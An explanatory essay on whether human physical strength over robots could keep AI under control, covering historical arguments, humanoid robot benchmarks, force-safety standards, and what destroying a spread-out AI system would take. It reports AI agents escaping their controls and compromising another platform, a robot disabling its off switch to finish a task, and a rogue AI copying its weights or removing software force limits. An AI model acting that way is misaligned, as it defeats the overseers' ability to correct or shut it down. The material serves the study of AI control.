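# Whether humans can be stronger than advanced robots, and why physical dominance may not settle the question of control

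## The claim that people could always destroy the machines

The argument from force is the claim that humans keep control of machines because they could always overpower or destroy them. People usually offer it in reply to fears of an AI takeover, a lasting loss of human control to AI systems, whether violent or not. The argument is older than the electronic computer and still common. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying of robots that people will "always have something to stop them", a "little gear" that disposes of any robot they dislike. *How can we stop robots rising up against the human race?*, an undated BBC Science Focus reply to a reader's question, suggests a more practical method: people could probably defeat a robot army by controlling its access to chargers, because batteries have improved far less than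 computers. Elon Musk has promised that people could overpower Tesla's humanoid robot.

All of these assurances concern machines with bodies. Much of the worry about AI concerns software, which offers force a different sort of target.

### What there is to destroy

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them with a body. Its actuators, mostly motors with gears, turn energy into movement, as muscles do. A humanoid is a robot shaped roughly like a human, usually with two legs and two arms.

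An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights by training, which means repeatedly and automatically adjusting them to improve the program's output. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Each running copy of the model is called an instance. Many thousands of instances can run from the same weights at once, most of them in data centres, which are buildings full of networked computers with large supplies of power and cooling. A robot may carry a model on board or take instructions from one in a distant data centre, in which case destroying the robot does not damage the model.

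A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its makers and users did not intend. Scribner describes a small-scale example from the summer of 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

An off switch works for one machine in one place. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. He said that doing the same globally would be "almost impossible". Part of the reason, according to Scribner, is that very capable systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Defenders also have to know where a system is running before they can cut its power, and a file that anyone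 can copy may be in places they don't know about.

### Butler, Turing and Wiener

On 13 June 1863 Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, published a letter titled *Darwin among the Machines* in the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". He applied the theory of evolution to machinery, tracing a line of descent from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern*, and observed that machines were developing far faster than plants and animals. He argued that usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection did for living things. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would be to them what intellect had been to humanity. He concluded that machines would one day rule, and he called for an immediate "war to the death" against them, with no exceptions.

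It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this, since the letter also imagines a fertile union between two steam engines. He then considered the objection that nobody could carry out such a war. If the war is impossible, he wrote, then "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". He meant that people could no longer bear to live without machines. He can hardly have meant that machines would win the fight, because in 1863 a few people with hammers could have wrecked almost any machine in existence. Being able to break any given machine doesn't mean being able to give up all machines, and the argument from force depends on both abilities if the danger ever comes from machines in general.

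Butler also made the best point for the other side, which is that machines needed people to feed them, repair them and, above all, make new ones. He thought this would continue until machines had reproductive organs of their own. Self-sufficiency is the modern name for the point at which machines could maintain and reproduce themselves without human labour.

In a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the mathematician Alan Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing made this concession in passing and did not assert that turning off the power would work. His other talk of that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), suggests that he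 doubted it. In it he expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long. He said they would not die, they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and at some stage people should expect them "to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Commentators have often read these passages as jokes. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, argues that they were satire with a serious argument, and finds the same argument in Turing's writings every year from 1947 to 1951.

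Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people might understand what a machine is doing too late to prevent damage, because machines already finished some tasks faster than anyone could follow. "We may not know, until too late, when to turn it off," he wrote. He entirely rejected the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put into it. Many who held that belief concluded that people could interfere with a machine at any time, and so dismissed Butler's warning. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the patient's muscles are sound but send back no information about where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed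 for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

The machines in the bottle factory don't resist their owner, who could have switched them off on any day of the six months. Wiener therefore disputes the assumption that people would know when to use their strength, not the claim that they have it. Better monitoring partly answers his objection, at least where damage builds slowly or one machine can monitor another.

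In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that people who propose simply switching off superintelligent machines overlook that the machines could anticipate this and resist. A robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. On Russell's account, this requires no wish to live, nor the malevolence and self-awareness that BBC Science Focus had listed among the requirements for a robot uprising. Russell thought the problem could be solved. A machine that aims to serve human values, but is unsure what they are, gains from letting people switch it off, because their attempt to do so is evidence that it was about to do something they did not want. Russell may be right, but the safeguard would then depend on the machine's goals and owe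 little to human strength.

### The argument in four premises

Popular versions of the argument from force tend to give only its opening claim. It needs more than that to reach its conclusion:

1. Humans can overpower or destroy any machine.
2. This will stay true.
3. Humans would notice the need to use force, agree to act, and accept the cost.
4. Whoever can destroy a thing controls it.

Therefore humans keep control of machines.

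A defender could drop premise 4 and claim only that people would destroy a dangerous machine before it took over. This more modest claim is easier to defend, but destroying the machine protects people only if they act in time, and they lose the machine whenever they do.

The comparison of human and robot bodies that follows and the studies of what it would take to destroy an AI system by force both test premise 1. Those studies also estimate what people would lose by taking the action that premise 3 assumes. Premise 2 depends on machines' self-improvement and multiplication, and on how long they need human labour. Political theory about why the physically stronger side does not always rule is relevant to premise 4. Work on deterrence and bargaining between people and AI concerns premises 3 and 4, since a threat of destruction gives people control only if the AI believes they would carry it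 out.

Premise 3 gets the least attention and may well be the weakest of the four. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, told Hall that "there are people involved", and that someone has to decide when it is time to act, possibly before all the information is in. Vermeer said that the incentives do not favour using a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a company that orders a shutdown loses business and falls behind its competitors. A law might partly change those incentives. In the summer of 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would oblige developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. That duty would still leave open who decides to use the switch, and when. The bill was still in committee in mid-September.

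Critics of premise 2 have two standard replies. One is that AI could improve itself by doing the research that makes later AI more capable, so any lead humans have today may not last. I. J. Good, who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, called the extreme case an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. The campaign group PauseAI reprints the passage.

The other reply is that machines may multiply. Anyone with an AI model's weights and enough computers can start more copies, and robots may one day build robots. Holden Karnofsky argues that a large population of AI systems could defeat humanity even if none of them were smarter than a person.

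### Control, and three meanings of "stronger"

Premise 4 depends on what control is. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on the loss of control to AI rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and goals that a person can reach only by luck, such as winning a lottery.

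Being in control in this sense requires four things. A controller must be able to set goals and reset them later, and must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues, borrowing from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, call requisite variety. Finally, the goals of the parts, whether employees, departments or machines, must fit the goals of the whole. Physical power is only part of the required capacity. How often the controller can intervene also matters, as does whether its decision-making would ever use the power it has. Teachers and governing parties can be in control with little or no physical means of intervention.

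Chin and colleagues focus on whether people get what they want and deliberately avoid speaking of control *over* something. Discussing people and machines requires a narrower definition based on the same idea, in which control is the ability to set and later change the goals that a system or a society pursues.

By this standard, premise 4 is false as it stands. A man with a sledgehammer can wreck a printing press, but he can't use the hammer to choose what it prints. He may get his way by threatening the printer, if the printer values the press and believes the threat. The power to destroy can therefore give control only through someone else's fears and expectations, and it is a further question whether an AI system would have anything like them.

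There may also be nobody to threaten. Chin and colleagues argue that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, for example when AI-generated fake evidence swamps a court. They also summarise how the philosopher Adam Bales divides AI takeovers. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they come to play the key role in settling humanity's future. Trump's "little gear" is a remedy for domination by robots, but it is much less clear what anyone would strike at in disenfranchisement, where the systems might be doing work that people had asked them to do.

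The word "stronger" causes similar trouble, because people use it in three senses.

- **Body against body.** One person and one robot meet, and the stronger is the one that can lift more, hit harder or pin the other down.
- **Armed side against armed side.** Here weapons, numbers, factories, supplies and organisation count, and the strength of any single body counts for little.
- **Power to decide what happens.** The stronger side is the one whose goals the system or the society pursues, which is to say the side in control.

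Physical dominance is the ability to win a contest of force, whether between bodies or between armed sides. It does not include the power to decide. Russell's article opens with gorillas, which would probably regret it if they had accidentally created humans, and their situation also shows how these kinds of power differ. An adult gorilla is much stronger than an unarmed person, but people with rifles are stronger than any number of gorillas. Rifles are only part of the reason that the survival of gorillas now depends on human decisions about forests, farming and mining, most of which people make without thinking about gorillas.

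Musk's promise about Tesla's robot concerns physical strength, while the plan to withhold chargers applies to a conflict between armed sides and assumes that humans would still control the power grid. Neither claim supports the other. Beating a humanoid robot in a wrestling match would be little evidence that people could win a war in which the machines' side might use drones or hire people.

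## Human bodies and robot bodies compared

Since August 2026 the fastest humanoids have been faster than any human on a prepared track. People still lift far more than the humanoids that compete in public, and they cope much better with obstacles, collisions and sudden stops. Predicting who would win a fight is partly guesswork, because public contests mostly match robots against robots, but a healthy adult could probably still knock down or disable most humanoids now on sale.

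Machines have been stronger than people since the steam age. James Nasmyth patented his steam hammer in 1842, and today the Japanese company FANUC sells a factory arm that lifts 2.3 tonnes. Nobody fears these machines as rivals, because they are bolted in place and people can leave the room. Mobile, general-purpose robots could follow people, so they are the relevant comparison for the argument from force.

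### Muscles and motors

Muscle gets its force from two proteins, actin and myosin, which lie in overlapping filaments inside each fibre. Heads on the myosin grip the actin, pull it about ten millionths of a millimetre, let go and grip again further along, using chemical fuel at each stroke. Huge numbers of these strokes shorten the muscle. A muscle can only pull, so a joint needs at least two, one for each direction. Human muscle pulls with roughly 25 to 30 newtons (N) per square centimetre of cross-section, a little less than the weight of three litres of water.

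Torque turns a limb, and it equals force multiplied by the force's distance from the joint. The large muscles at the front of the thigh can pull with more than 5,000 N, but their tendon passes only about four centimetres from the centre of the knee, so they produce about 200 newton-metres (N·m). Strong athletes reach about 300 N·m.

An electric motor produces torque by passing current through coils of wire in a magnetic field. Most robot motors spin fast but produce little torque, so engineers add gears. A ten-to-one gear multiplies the torque by ten and divides the speed by ten. Park Hae-won, who leads the humanoid laboratory at the South Korean institute KAIST, points out in AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) that a motor simply creates rotation, rather than pulling and extending as muscle does, so an engineer can mount it at the joint. Heat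 usually limits the torque. Doubling the current roughly doubles the torque but quadruples the heat in the coils, so a motor can hold its peak torque only briefly.

Good robots now match or slightly exceed strong people in peak torque at a single joint. Han Gang, a motion-control expert at the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, says in People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) that 300 N·m joints were in use in 2025 and stronger ones have since spread across the industry. The robot maker Unitree lists 360 N·m for the knee of its H1 humanoid.

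The gap in power, the rate of doing work, is much wider. Han's centre also builds Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid that jumped 3.4 metres from a standing start in August 2026. According to a referee in Global Times' *China's humanoid robots break records at WHRG* (2026), an instrument read the height from a chip at the lowest point of the body, so part of the figure must come from folding the legs. If folding added 0.7 m and the legs pushed through half a metre before take-off, the robot's centre of mass then rose about 2.7 m, which takes a launch speed of 7.3 metres per second and a push of about 0.14 seconds. That is 31 joules of work per kilogram of robot, at an average power of about 230 watts per kilogram. The same calculation for a very good human jumper, who raises the centre of mass by perhaps 0.6 m, gives about 40 watts per kilogram. The distances are guesses, but more cautious ones still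 leave the robot several times ahead.

### Lifting, endurance and repair

The table below lists the makers' figures for three well-known humanoid robots. The last row gives rough figures for a man who trains regularly.

| | Height and mass | Strength | Energy supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1 | 1.8 m, 47 kg | 360 N·m at the knee | 0.86 kWh battery |
| Figure 02 | 1.68 m, 70 kg | carries 20 kg | 2.25 kWh battery, about 5 hours |
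| Boston Dynamics Atlas (2026 version) | 1.9 m, 90 kg | lifts 50 kg briefly, 30 kg repeatedly | about 4 hours |
| Trained man | 1.8 m, 80 kg | 200–300 N·m at the knee; lifts 150 kg or more from the floor | a day's work on ordinary meals |

People can lift much more than humanoid robots. The winner of the first humanoid weightlifting title, at the same Beijing event as the 3.4-metre jump, lifted 15 kg first and finished with 16 kg, according to TechNode's *Chinese humanoid robot team wins first weightlifting title after lifting 16kg* (2026). The Georgian weightlifter Lasha Talakhadze raised 267 kg above his head in 2021. One robot can throw its own body three metres into the air while another struggles with a weight many teenagers could lift, partly because designers usually give arms much weaker motors than legs. Balance is probably the larger reason, since a weight held in front of the body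 or overhead moves the combined centre of mass, and the controller has to correct for it constantly. The Atlas figure of 50 kg suggests that humanoid hardware can lift much more than 16 kg.

Humanoid robots use stored energy more efficiently than people do, but people carry far more of it. The H1's battery holds about 740 kilocalories, the energy of one good meal, and Figure 02's holds about 1,900, close to a day's food for a small adult. Motors turn most of that energy into movement, whereas muscle converts only about a quarter of its fuel. But a kilogram of body fat stores roughly 35 times as much energy as a kilogram of good battery, so a person who misses lunch can keep walking until evening and well beyond, while a humanoid falls over when its battery runs out. Guarding the chargers could therefore help people defeat robots, at least while people do the guarding and the robots cannot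 bring spare batteries.

Robots have the advantage over shorter periods because motors don't tire the way muscles do. In April 2026 the humanoid Lightning, made by the phone company Honor, ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) gives the human record as 57 minutes 20 seconds. A year earlier, Tiangong Ultra won the first half marathon for humanoid robots in 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025).

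Human bodies also repair themselves. Skin and bones heal, and muscle slightly damaged in training grows back stronger. A robot's worn gears and cracked housing stay damaged until someone replaces them. But a technician with a spare can replace a robot's arm in an afternoon, while a broken human arm takes about two months to heal and a lost one never grows back. Neither kind of repair matters much in a single fight. In a long conflict, the machines' side would need workshops, spare parts and workers to fit them, and humans currently do most of that work.

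### The World Humanoid Robot Games of August 2026

At the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that the same model had run 9.39 and 8.86 seconds earlier that week. Euronews' *Robots sprint and play football at first world games in Beijing* (2025) gives the winning time at the first Games, in August 2025, as 21.50 seconds, which many ten-year-olds could have beaten.

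Robots also beat the human records for 400 and 1,500 metres. Tiangong Ultra's times come from People's Daily, and the human records come from *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026). The table also includes Lightning's half marathon and average speeds calculated from the times.

| Distance | Best humanoid | Men's record | Humanoid's average speed | Man's average speed |
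|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 11.6 m/s | 10.4 m/s |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 10.5 m/s | 9.3 m/s |
| 1,500 m | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26 s | 10.6 m/s | 7.3 m/s |
| Half marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s | 7.0 m/s | 6.1 m/s |

The most striking result is in the third row, where Tiangong Ultra averaged a higher speed over 1,500 metres than Bolt did over 100. A human runner slows by about 30 per cent between those distances, while the robot slows by less than 10 per cent. Matt Bundle, a biomechanics expert at the University of Montana, told AsiaOne that even world-class sprinters tire in the last 20 metres of the 100, which a robot need not do.

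The jumping results improved even faster. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* records a best standing high jump of 95.6 cm in 2025 and one of 2.88 m at the opening of the 2026 Games. The 3.4 m jump came a few days later. News reports compare these figures with Javier Sotomayor's 2.45 m, but the events differ because he took a run-up and had to clear a bar. Jumping from a standing start is harder, and the robot still went almost a metre higher. The smallest robot at the Games, which was 80 cm tall, jumped only about 19 cm.

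None of these times replaces a human record, because the robots ran in separate categories and under different conditions, as Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* points out. The organisers sorted robots by size and required most sporting events to be fully autonomous, meaning that nobody steered the robots by remote control. People's Daily lists an exception for "the 100-meter and 400-meter obstacle races", which leaves it unclear whether the plain 100 metres was also exempt. In 2025 the winner of that race was the only competitor to run it without remote control, according to Wang (2025), in *Guangdong humanoid robots sprint to victory at Beijing world games*. Remote control makes little difference to a comparison of bodies, but it is important to the argument from force because a robot that needs a human operator would struggle to rebel.

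Tiangong Ultra runs quite differently from Bolt. It starts upright, without blocks, and in its first record run it stood still for almost a second, apparently because it had not detected the starting signal. Iain Hunter, who advises the American athletics federation, estimated that Bolt would have reached five metres almost two seconds before the robot. It then made up the difference with short, very quick steps, taking more than 50 to Bolt's 41. Short steps may also help it stay upright.

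Several robots in the 100 metres final, including the winner, failed to stop safely after the finishing line and ran into a padded barrier. Sparks flew, staff ran in with fire extinguishers, and nearly all the runners left on stretchers. TechRadar's *Robots have smashed human world records for the 100m sprint* called stopping safely the biggest hurdle. Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* describes other robots that collapsed when the starting pistol fired or twitched abruptly on the obstacle course. One weightlifting robot crashed into the judges' table. Only one team, made up of Tiangong robots, finished the 4×100-metre relay. It took 4 minutes 11.44 seconds, while the human record is under 37 seconds. A team member said passing the baton was the difficult part, because two large robots easily collide in a lane 2.1 metres wide.

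Robots also showed signs of better recovery. In the 400 metres, a Tiangong robot tripped over a rival lying on the track, corrected its posture and won in record time. Xingzai, a humanoid from the company Galbot, fell over during a tennis match against the former professional Zheng Jie, then got up and continued. A tennis opponent is much less predictable than an empty lane, so the match is probably better evidence than the sprint of what a robot could do against a person trying to defeat it.

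Zhao Tongyang, founder of the robot maker EngineAI, told Yicai Global that the Games showed humans could no longer outrun or outfight robots. Zhao is right about running. But the kickboxing matches were between robots with the same weaknesses, so winning one doesn't show that a robot could beat a person. Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the centre that built the winning sprinter, was more modest, giving today's humanoids 60 points out of 100 and saying the rest depended on stable control over long periods. Randolph's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warns that seeing a machine do one thing well "fools us" into crediting it with a person's general competence.

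Weight would also matter in a real fight, and the running results don't measure its effect. Tiangong Ultra weighed about 55 kg in 2025, and its makers have since made it lighter. The H1 weighs 47 kg. Combat sports use weight classes because a heavier opponent is so hard to move, and both robots would be matched with small adults. Against a large man, they would depend on speed and on limbs that feel no pain. The man would be punching metal, but he could aim for the cameras or cables, or try to get the robot onto the floor.

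### Makers' claims and a lawsuit

The race times come from a public competition with officials, but most other figures for humanoids come from the companies that sell them. Nine days before the 2026 final, Unitree published a video of a prototype called Superman and said it reached 12.66 metres per second, just above the 12.42 usually quoted for Bolt's peak. TechSpot's *Unitree shows off its new Superman robot* pointed out that nobody had verified the number and that reaching a top speed is different from completing a race. In April, Unitree had announced a peak of 10.1 metres per second for its H1 but conceded that the measuring equipment might have been inaccurate. The Superman claim is still unverified, though it became easier to believe once Tiangong Ultra had averaged 11.6 metres per second over a full 100 metres with a poor start, which implies a considerably higher peak.

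Companies have less reason to publish how hard their robots can hit. The best-known figures come from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the Californian company Figure AI, sued it on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Bloomberg Law reported the filing in *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gruendel alleges that Figure dismissed him days after he warned its executives that the robots were dangerous.

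Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports Gruendel's claim that in July 2025 he ran impact tests in which the robot moved at "super-human speed" and struck with a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing beside it and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. According to the complaint, the company at first cooperated with his effort to add an emergency stop button, then largely abandoned it. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* identifies the robot in the tests as Figure 02 and adds the allegation that the chief engineer removed a safety feature because he disliked its appearance.

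A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel "for poor performance" and that his allegations were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. News coverage since then appears to report no judgment or settlement, so the numbers remain one side's account of its own tests.

They are not implausible, though. Walilko, Viano and Bir measured the punches of seven Olympic boxers in 2005 and found an average peak force of about 3,400 N. Blows to the head can break bones at forces of that order. A machine with the joint torques listed above ought to be able to hit as hard as a trained boxer. The refrigerator was stationary, however, so hitting it doesn't show whether a robot could land the same blow on a moving person.

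### Weakness by design

A designer can also make a robot weak on purpose. Elon Musk promised to do this when he announced Tesla's humanoid, later named Optimus, in August 2021. *Tesla Bot Prototype Coming In 2022 To Rid Us Of Boring Work* (Mihalascu, 2021) quotes him as saying that Tesla was designing the robot so that, "at a physical level", people "can run away from it and most likely overpower it", though he hoped nobody would ever need to. The robot was to be 1.73 m tall, weigh 57 kg and move at up to 8 km/h. It would be able to carry 20 kg and lift 68 kg, according to *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet* (Morris, 2021).

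The promise was reasonable on those figures for a fit adult, but doubtful for many other people. Eight kilometres an hour is a slow jog. Most healthy people can go faster for a few minutes, but small children, anyone carrying one, and many elderly people cannot. The robot would keep the same pace until its battery ran down. A lift of 68 kg is more than many adults could manage safely.

The prototype that Tesla showed in September 2022 weighed 73 kg, 16 more than planned, and had a 2.3 kWh battery. At the same event, Tesla showed one of the robot's leg actuators lifting a concert grand piano that weighed about half a tonne. The next version, in December 2023, was 10 kg lighter, and Tesla said it walked 30 per cent faster. These changes did not break Musk's promise, which was a statement of intent, not a specification, and applied only to Tesla. Tiangong Ultra, made by another company, averaged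 almost 42 km/h in the Beijing final, five times the limit that Musk had offered as reassurance.

### Force limits and a worked example

ISO/TS 15066, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016, sets limits on how hard a robot may press or strike each part of the body when it shares a workspace with people. The limits are meant to keep contact around the point where pressure begins to hurt, well short of serious injury. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes this material in its second part.

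The calculation treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring. Let *k* be the stiffness of the spring and *F* the largest force allowed. A spring under force *F* has absorbed the energy

E = F² / 2k

so this is the most energy that a collision may put into the body.

The next step is to turn the energy into a speed. When two objects collide, the energy that can go into squashing them depends on their relative speed *v* and on their reduced mass μ, which combines the two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂:

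μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

The reduced mass is always smaller than the lighter of the two, because a light object gets knocked away before it can absorb much. The energy available is ½μv². Setting this equal to F²/2k and solving for *v* gives the highest permissible speed:

v ≤ F / √(μk)

ISO/TS 15066 allows a robot to press on a person's chest with up to 140 N if the person is trapped, and to hit it with up to 280 N if the impact is brief and the person can recoil. It gives the chest a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m), so a 280 N impact presses the chest in by about 11 millimetres. The permitted energy is 280² / (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules. A one-kilogram bag of sugar delivers roughly the same energy after falling 16 centimetres.

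If a humanoid with the 70 kg mass of Figure 02 walks into someone with its whole body, the reduced mass is 40 × 70 / 110, or about 25.5 kg. The highest permissible speed is then 280 / √(25.5 × 25,000), or about 0.35 metres per second, which is about a quarter of a person's strolling pace. At the 1.2 metres per second that Figure lists for its robot, the collision would carry about 18 joules, nearly twelve times the limit. A single arm may move faster because it is lighter. If its effective mass is 4 kg, its limit is about 0.93 metres per second.

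The numbers are low because the limits are strict. Two people who bump into each other at a street corner may well exceed them without being hurt. The spring model also leaves out clothing, padding and how a person yields when pushed. It is better at finding a safe speed than at predicting injuries. The standard makes no extra allowance for brief impacts to the skull, forehead or face, because designers should prevent those contacts altogether. If Gruendel's "threshold of pain" was something like the chest limits, his factor of twenty would mean a force between 2,800 and 5,600 N, about the force of a boxer's punch.

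Even a robot that stays within the speed limit may fall on someone. The energy of a fall is mass times gravity times the height through which the centre of mass drops. For a 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 m, this is 70 × 9.8 × 0.8, or about 550 joules, some 350 times the 1.6 joules allowed at the chest. The floor and the robot's own frame would normally absorb most of this energy, but even one per cent of it delivered to a person's chest would be more than three times the limit.

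The risk of falling also makes a humanoid hard to stop safely. The usual way to make an industrial robot safe is to stop it and cut the power. An arm with brakes, bolted to the floor, then stays where it is. A humanoid balances by constantly making small corrections with its motors, so cutting the power makes it topple, possibly onto the person who stopped it. The draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning those that must keep working to stay upright, and it has to define a safe stop for them. Such a robot might crouch or sit down before its motors switch off, but that takes time and requires a working controller, so the off switch on a humanoid is less simple than the cable Vermeer had in mind.

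### Who can remove the limits

Such standards prevent accidents. They depend on a maker that wants to avoid hurting people and a factory owner who has studied the risks of the particular job, including whatever the robot is holding. A robot arm that moves slowly enough to pass the chest test can still do serious harm if it is holding a knife.

The limits are also part of an ISO standard, which is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an insurer requires it. European Union law requires machinery to be safe. Companies usually show that their machinery is safe by following a recognised standard, but they may show it by other means. Nobody would apply a pain limit to a military humanoid, and the organisers of the Beijing sprint did not apply one either. At its average speed in the final, and at the 55 kg it weighed in 2025, Tiangong Ultra would have struck a bystander's chest with about a thousand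 times the permitted energy, so a padded wall was the appropriate precaution.

The argument from force depends heavily on where a robot's limits are, and some are in the hardware. A small motor cannot produce a large torque for long, whatever instructions it receives, and light limbs carry less energy than heavy ones at the same speed. A mechanical clutch can slip when the load gets too high, and soft padding spreads a blow over a wider area. Someone has to open the robot and change its parts to remove such a limit.

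Other limits are in software. The program that controls the motors may cap their speed and torque, stop the arm when it senses unexpected contact, or slow the robot when a camera detects a person nearby. Manufacturers often put the most important of these limits on a separate safety controller, with duplicated circuits and restricted access, which makes them hard to change, whether by accident or on purpose. But because they are still software, an update from the manufacturer or an intruder with enough access can alter them.

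Musk's phrase "at a physical level" suggests that hardware would limit the robot's strength. That would be a better safeguard than a software limit, but it conflicts with what people want robots for. A robot that lifts 68 kg has to push upwards with about 670 N, almost five times the 140 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows against a trapped person's chest. If its motors were too weak to exceed 140 N, it could not lift more than about 14 kg, and few warehouses would buy it. A useful humanoid will therefore nearly always be stronger than is safe near people, and will depend on software to limit its force. A rogue AI that gained control of that software could not make the motors stronger, but it could remove the limit and use their full strength.

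## What it would take to destroy an AI system by force

To destroy an AI system, rather than just a robot it directs, people have to reach the computers that run it and every copy of its weights that could be used to restart it. How hard this is depends mostly on how many places the system occupies and whether anyone knows where they are. If it occupies a few known data centres, people can stop it by cutting the power. If it has spread around the world, every method researchers have examined so far is doubtful, and most would also do great harm to people.

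### The possible targets

AI systems need hardware, electricity and stored files, and force can reach all of these somewhere.

| Target | What its loss would stop | What would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Robot bodies | Whatever those robots were doing | The model, and robots elsewhere |
| Data centres | Every instance running in them | Instances and stored weights in other places |
| Power supply | Computers in the area, once their backup power runs out | The hardware and the stored weights, which work again when power returns |
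| Chip factories | The supply of new AI chips | Every chip already made |
| Network links | Copying to new places, and control of distant robots | Instances that need no connection, including models on board robots |
| Stored weights | Any restart from that copy | Running instances, and all other copies |

Cutting the grid supply to a data centre may not stop it right away, because most have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators that usually have enough fuel on site for a day or two. If the authorities black out a whole district to stop one data centre, the surrounding homes lose power at once while the servers keep running. Switching off the electricity inside the building is quicker and does less harm, but it requires someone to get in.

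Cutting the network links contains an AI system without destroying it. An isolated instance keeps running and may still control equipment in the same building, but it can no longer send out copies of itself or direct robots in another city.

Chip factories are a tempting target because there are so few of them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) point out in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that a few dozen advanced factories make the chips on which AI progress depends, and that they are expensive, large and fragile. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They think a worldwide stop to chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades, and that one country might impose it alone as a last resort.

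Closing the factories would weaken an AI that is already running only as its existing chips wore out, though, which takes years. Any delay in closing them would also leave more computing power in place. Barnett and his co-authors cite a forecast that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, waiting a year would roughly triple the amount left.

### Why destroying one copy leaves the others running

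Each running instance has a copy of the weights in its own computer's memory. Destroying that computer doesn't affect the other instances, and neither does deleting the file they were all loaded from.

Copying the file is easy. The largest openly published models have a trillion weights or more. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. Running the model takes more equipment, because the computer has to hold all the weights in fast memory. Eight of the best AI chips of 2025 can hold a one-terabyte model, and they fit in a single server about the size of a kitchen oven. The server draws 10 to 15 kilowatts, so a well-wired office could house one.

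A 100-megawatt data centre, by contrast, can power thousands of such servers. Force could therefore be very useful even if it missed some copies. An AI system that lost its data centres and kept one server could do only a tiny fraction of its former work, and a copy on an unplugged drive does nothing until someone connects it. But a surviving instance could spread again if it found more computers. To end the danger permanently, people would have to destroy every copy or keep the remaining ones away from computers indefinitely.

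Destroying every copy gets harder very quickly as the number of sites rises. Suppose that there are *n* sites, and that defenders have the same chance *p* of finding and destroying the copy at each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting them all is

P = pⁿ

With a 99 per cent chance of success at each site, the defenders have about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at all of them if there are 10 sites, 37 per cent if there are 100, and 0.004 per cent if there are 1,000. In practice the outcomes would not be independent, because a good detection method might find nearly all the copies and a single blind spot might hide hundreds. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, but it shows why even a very high success rate at each site may not be enough.

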